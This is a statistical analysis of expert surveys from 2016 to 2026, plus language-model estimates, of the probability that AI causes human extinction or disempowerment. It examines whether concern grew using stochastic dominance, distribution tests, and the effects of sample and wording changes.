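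The researchers' answers varied more than the models' answers, and the gap is far wider in ratios than in percentage points. The standard deviation was 23.0 percentage points for the researchers and 4.6 for the models, a fivefold difference. The top of the models' middle 90% was about 4.5 times the bottom. The researchers' middle 90% began at 0%, so their ratio is infinite, or 700 if the zeros are counted as 0.1%.

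The choice of average hardly matters for the models. Their mean of 10.2% was close to their median, and answers with that mean and spread would typically have a geometric mean of about 9%. Odds work well for data like this, and the study uses them to measure how answers varied between models. A tenfold increase in a model's price, which the study treats as a rough guide to its capability, was associated with odds of extinction or disempowerment 1.29 times as high. This corresponds to an estimate of 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end of the market and 13.2% for one at the expensive end.

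The models' agreement is not evidence that 10% is correct. According to the study, their answers probably echo training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Combining the 241 answers as if each rested on separate evidence would count much of the same material many times. The error would be most obvious in an extremized pool, which would push the estimate well below 10% only because many models had repeated that figure.

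## Whether expert concern grew between 2016 and 2024

In the strictest sense, concern has grown between two survey waves if the share of respondents who answered *x* or more did not fall at any probability *x* and rose at one or more. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. When it holds, no median, mean, geometric mean or tail share can fall. If the share rose at some probabilities and fell at others, whether concern grew depends on which summary the analyst uses.

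AI Impacts has published only a few points on each ESPAI curve. These are enough to show that two waves fail the test if one summary statistic rose and another fell, but confirming that any two waves pass would require the full set of answers.

### Why no summary can fall

If the later curve is nowhere below the earlier one, then with respondents ranked from least to most worried, the later wave's answer is at least as high at every percentile. The median and quartiles are answers at particular percentiles, and the mean averages over all percentiles, so none of them can fall. The geometric mean cannot fall either, because taking logarithms keeps the answers in the same order. A tail share is the height of the curve at one point, so it cannot fall.

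The invented panels show the difference between dominance and crossing. Suppose the five experts in panel A who raised their answers had still done so, but the two most alarmed had stayed at 20% and 50%. The mean would have risen from 9.9% to 10.8%, the geometric mean from 3.5% to 5.6% and the tail share from 30% to 40%. The median would still have been 5%, but the panel would clearly have become more concerned.

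In panel B, the two most alarmed experts' estimates fell to 10%, and the curves cross there. The table gives the height of each curve over each range of *x*, which excludes the lower number and includes the higher one.

| Range of *x* | Panel A | Panel B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 90% | 100% | +10 points |
| 1% to 2% | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| 2% to 3% | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
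| 3% to 5% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 5% to 10% | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 10% to 20% | 20% | 0% | −20 points |
| 20% to 50% | 10% | 0% | −10 points |

Multiplying each gap by the width of its range gives the area between the curves. B gains 0.9 percentage points below 10% and loses 5.0 above it, so its mean is 4.1 points lower. The geometric mean uses the same gaps but measures the widths on a logarithmic scale, where B gains 0.48 and loses 0.23, so its geometric mean is higher. An analyst choosing between these results has to judge whether a move from 1% to 2% matters as much as one from 10% to 20%, which can't be settled by a statistical test.

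### The verdict for each pair of waves

The next table keeps the ESPAI questions apart. It has no column for the geometric mean, for want of published figures.

| Waves | Question | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | Outcome question | 5% both times | – | – |
| 2022 to 2023 | Outcome question | 5% both times | down 5 points | down 10 points |
| 2022 to 2023 | General version | 5% both times | up 0.5 points | from 50% or less to 47% |
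| 2022 to 2023 | Loss-of-control version | 10% both times | down 1.1 points | from 50% or more to 51% |
| 2023 to 2024 | General version | from 5% to 10% | up 2.1 points | from 47% to 50% or more |
| 2023 to 2024 | Three direct versions, pooled | from 5% (inferred) to 10% | up 1.6 points | up 4 points |

The median answer to the outcome question did not rise between 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. That increase is more than three times its standard error, even if only 170 people answered the question in 2016, about as many as answered one on safety research.

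Answers to other questions moved in the same direction. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and that the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 68%. They conclude that researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic. But without a mean or 10% tail share for 2016, it is impossible to tell whether the probabilities respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes rose across the whole distribution or only at its upper end.

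Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) ran a survey outside the ESPAI series in late 2019. They put a nearly identical outcome question to researchers, mostly authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The median for "extremely bad" among the 373 who answered was 2%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the median more than halved in three years and then recovered in the next three.

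The drop in the median from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019 may overstate the change in opinion. Most of the 2019 respondents were considering a weaker kind of AI than HLMI, one that does more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median could also have fallen this far if the share of respondents giving at least 5% had slipped only from 51% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 answers as consistent with those from 2016. Still, anyone who cites the 5% medians from 2016, 2022 and 2023 as evidence that opinion did not change should also mention the 2% median from 2019.

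Between 2022 and 2023, concern fell on the outcome question by both the mean and the tail share. No published summary rose, so the 2023 curve may be below the 2022 curve everywhere. Whether it is depends on how many respondents answered 0%. A quarter did in 2022. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both of the extreme outcomes, so at most 36% can have answered 0% for the worst one. If fewer than 25% did, the curves cross, and the geometric mean could have risen even though the mean fell by more than a third.

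On the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, almost nothing changed, and Grace and colleagues call the results "very similar".

### The quartiles in 2023 and 2024

The rise between 2023 and 2024 looks large or small depending on the summary statistic. On the general version of the question, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. The upper quartile rose from about 20% in 2023 to 25% in the December 2024 chart that Hanania reproduces, while the lower quartile stayed at about 1%.

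The 2023 quartiles are inferred from the interquartile range of 19 points, but they cannot be far off. The lower quartile cannot be higher than the median of 5%, so the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%, and 20% is the only number in that range that many people would give.

Neither quartile fell, which is consistent with a curve that rose or stayed level throughout. But the 2024 quartiles probably combine answers to all three direct versions of the question, so some of the apparent rise from 20% to 25% may come from the loss-of-control version, which draws higher answers.

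The upper quartile is almost as fragile as the median. Portfolio reports that 26% of the pooled answers in 2024 were 25% or higher. If that share had been just over one percentage point lower, the upper quartile would have dropped below 25%, probably to 20%. Even if opinion had not changed, a new sample of the same size would have about a one in five chance of producing that drop.

The rise in the mean is partly separate evidence, because the people who pushed the median to 10% contributed little to it. Across the three direct versions, the share giving 10% or more rose by about four points. If all those people had moved from 5% to 10%, the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points. It rose by 1.6 points, from 16.6% (the three 2023 means weighted by their numbers of respondents) to 18.2%. Most of the remaining 1.4 points probably came from people who answered well above 10%. If answers were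 as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, the whole rise is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely, though not extremely unlikely, to be due to chance.

The geometric mean could still have fallen. Doubling the answers of four in every hundred respondents would raise it by about 3%, but if one in a hundred switched from 1% to 0%, that change would lower it by about 7%, assuming the analyst counted 0% as 0.001%.

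Researchers became more worried about AI in some respects but not others. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who said the same of manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose slightly, from 70% to 72%. About a third of respondents in both years said they would be most optimistic if AI progress slowed down, but the share of all respondents who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. This could mean that a minority became more alarmed while most people's views barely changed.

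### Tests that compare whole distributions

An analyst who tests the median, the mean and several tail shares separately can always report whichever changed most. Tests of whole distributions avoid this by comparing the two curves everywhere at once. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

*D* = max |*S*₂(*x*) − *S*₁(*x*)|,

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the heights of the earlier and later curves. The Wasserstein distance is the total area between the curves, counting every gap as positive. It equals the average number of percentage points by which answers would have to move to turn one set into the other.

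For panels A and B, the largest gap between the curves is 20 points and the Wasserstein distance is 0.9 + 5.0 = 5.9 points. The means differ by only 4.1 points because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the mean. When the curves do not cross, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the means, so comparing the two numbers is a quick way to check for crossing.

Either distance can be used in a randomisation test. The analyst pools the answers from both waves, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measures the distance between the groups. She repeats this several thousand times and counts how often the distance is at least as large as the one between the actual waves. The method suits ESPAI because it works even when many answers are the same round numbers, whereas the standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test do not allow for such ties.

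Zhang and colleagues ran randomisation tests with both distances on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. They combined the individual forecasts into one curve for 2016 and one for 2019, each giving the probability of arrival by a given year, and compared the curves over 2019–2080. They found no significant difference, and the year by which arrival had a 50% probability moved only from 2058 to 2060. Their curves show a group's combined forecast, whereas an exceedance curve shows how individual answers vary, so the same test on catastrophe answers would compare something somewhat different.

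No one appears to have published a test comparing catastrophe answers between two ESPAI waves. The closest is the Brown–Forsythe test in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which compares only the spread of researchers' answers with that of AI models' answers.

Part of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is possible with published figures alone, since *D* is at least as large as any gap an analyst already knows about. For samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the result is significant at the 5% level if *D* is greater than about

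1.36 × √((*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂)).

| Comparison | Largest known gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, 2022 to 2023 | 10 points | 6.3 points |
| General version, 2022 to 2023 | 3 points at most, at the 10% threshold | 11.7 points |
| Three direct versions pooled, 2023 to 2024 | 4.3 points | 4.4 points |

The outcome question easily passes the whole-curve test, whatever the rest of its curve looks like, so its answers did change between 2022 and 2023. The general version had so few respondents in 2022 that the test could have missed even a ten-point fall. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is borderline, and would be significant if the gap were slightly larger than 4.3 points somewhere else on the curve. At the 10% threshold alone, the same rise is 2.7 standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a change. The whole-curve test requires a larger gap because it allows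 for the possibility that the analyst chose the threshold after seeing where the gap was most striking.

A significant result would show only that the answers had changed. To test for growth in the strict sense, the analyst would have to look separately at the largest gap in favour of each wave. For panels A and B, both gaps are 20 points, so neither panel dominates.

Researchers could run these tests properly with individual respondents' answers. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper covers the 2022 and 2023 waves and links to anonymised data. In December 2024, AI Impacts also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey by Ben Weinstein-Raun, with open-source code. Testing the most recent rise would require the individual answers from 2024 as well.

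### New respondents or changed minds

A summary statistic can change between surveys because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. When ESPAI expanded from two venues to six in 2023, authors from the original two still made up 58% of respondents. Grace and colleagues found that this group's answers closely matched the full sample's, but because the full sample includes the group, the comparison understates any difference between the group and the other respondents. A five-point gap between the group and the full sample would mean a gap of about 12 points between the group and everyone else.

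Even if the surveys had drawn from the same venues each year, many respondents would have been new. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so at least half of the sample had not yet been working in that area when AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey. Changes in the results since 2016 therefore mostly reflect changes in who works in the field and what they believe when they enter it, and are weak evidence about whether individual researchers became more worried.

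To see whether individuals change their minds, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers for the analysis. Those 49 people's combined forecast of the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecast from the new 2019 sample was only two years later than the one from 2016. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it illustrates how individuals could move their forecasts later while the average for the field hardly changed.

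The completion rate also rose, from 73% of respondents in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If unconcerned people were more likely to quit in 2022, that year's results overstated concern, and part of the later fall on the outcome question came from the change in dropout. But the direct questions came later in the survey, so they should have lost at least as many unconcerned people, and their results did not fall.

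### Forecasts from 2026

The most recent ESPAI answers date from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave separate forecasts for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

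| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom right corner matches ESPAI's 2024 median, but the two figures come from different questions. The panel's question asks about the death of a tenth of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction, which should raise its probabilities. But it also leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death and stops at 2100, while the general version of the ESPAI question has no time limit, and both differences should lower them. The 10% also applies only if AI progresses rapidly. Because of these differences, the panel's forecasts cannot extend the ESPAI trend to 2026.

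Concern can grow even if no expert comes to see powerful AI as more dangerous. For 2100, the panel's figures put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% with rapid progress and 2% in the other scenario. If an expert accepts these figures, assumes that one of the two scenarios must occur, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall probability of a catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she later raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, it becomes 6%. ESPAI respondents came to expect HLMI sooner between 2023 and 2024, so a similar shift may have contributed to the rise on the direct questions. The missing 2024 result for the outcome question would help to distinguish this explanation from a growing belief that powerful AI is dangerous.

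### Whether guesses can show a trend

One objection to using these surveys is that the probabilities are guesses and depend on how the survey asks for them. Scientific American published a version of this objection in 2024, arguing that questions about extinction promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Grace and colleagues accept much of the point about wording, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question can greatly alter the answers, even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to what will happen.

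The usual reply is that a distorted measure can still detect change if the distortion stays the same, just as bathroom scales that read two kilos too high can still show whether somebody has gained weight. Asking the question in the same words each time should keep the distortion roughly constant.

This reply holds for some summaries but not for others. Suppose the wording makes everybody exaggerate by the same rule, so that a person who believes 1% writes 5%, a person who believes 3% writes 10%, and so on. The answers would be useless as probabilities, but a more worried person would still give a higher answer. So if the later curve of answers dominated the earlier one, the later curve of actual beliefs would dominate too. But when the curves cross, a rule that stretches one part of the scale can make the average answer rise even though the average belief fell, much as switching to logarithms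 reverses the comparison between panels A and B.

In ESPAI, some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), and others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. The two groups' forecasts are decades apart, even though the ideas are so close that the forecasts should be similar. The table shows the year by which each group gave its milestone an even chance. The 2024 figures are from Portfolio.

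| Wave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | between 2116 and 2164 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

If the two events are as close together as they seem, at least one column of forecasts must be badly wrong. Yet both forecasts moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024, so even someone who trusted neither date could conclude that researchers had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the forecast for tasks hardly changed, while the one for occupations moved later.

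Some ESPAI medians stayed the same when the survey repeated a question's wording. The median probability that technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median for 30 years was 80% each time. Heaping on round numbers may have helped keep these medians constant, but their stability suggests that the answers are more than random noise.

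The catastrophe questions do worse on the same test. Their wording stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, but only the answers to the outcome question clearly fell. If the questions measured the same attitude with a constant distortion, the answers should have moved together. Either the questions measure different attitudes, or something other than the wording changed.

The questionnaire changed between the two waves. ChatGPT also came out in that time, so respondents may have had something different in mind when they read "future AI advances". By December 2024, a researcher could also have read in the news that a large share of her colleagues gave extinction a 10% chance or more, and might have settled on 10% for that reason. Her answer would reflect what had become normal to say, which is still a change in attitude, though perhaps not the one a reader would infer from a doubled median.

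Grace and colleagues tested for this kind of problem elsewhere in the 2023 survey. They had added an example to their definition of AI safety research, so they randomly gave respondents either the old definition or the new one. The answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.56), and the researchers combined them. If a future wave gave a random part of its sample the 2022 questionnaire in its original order, the same comparison would show how much of the fall on the outcome question came from changes to the questionnaire.
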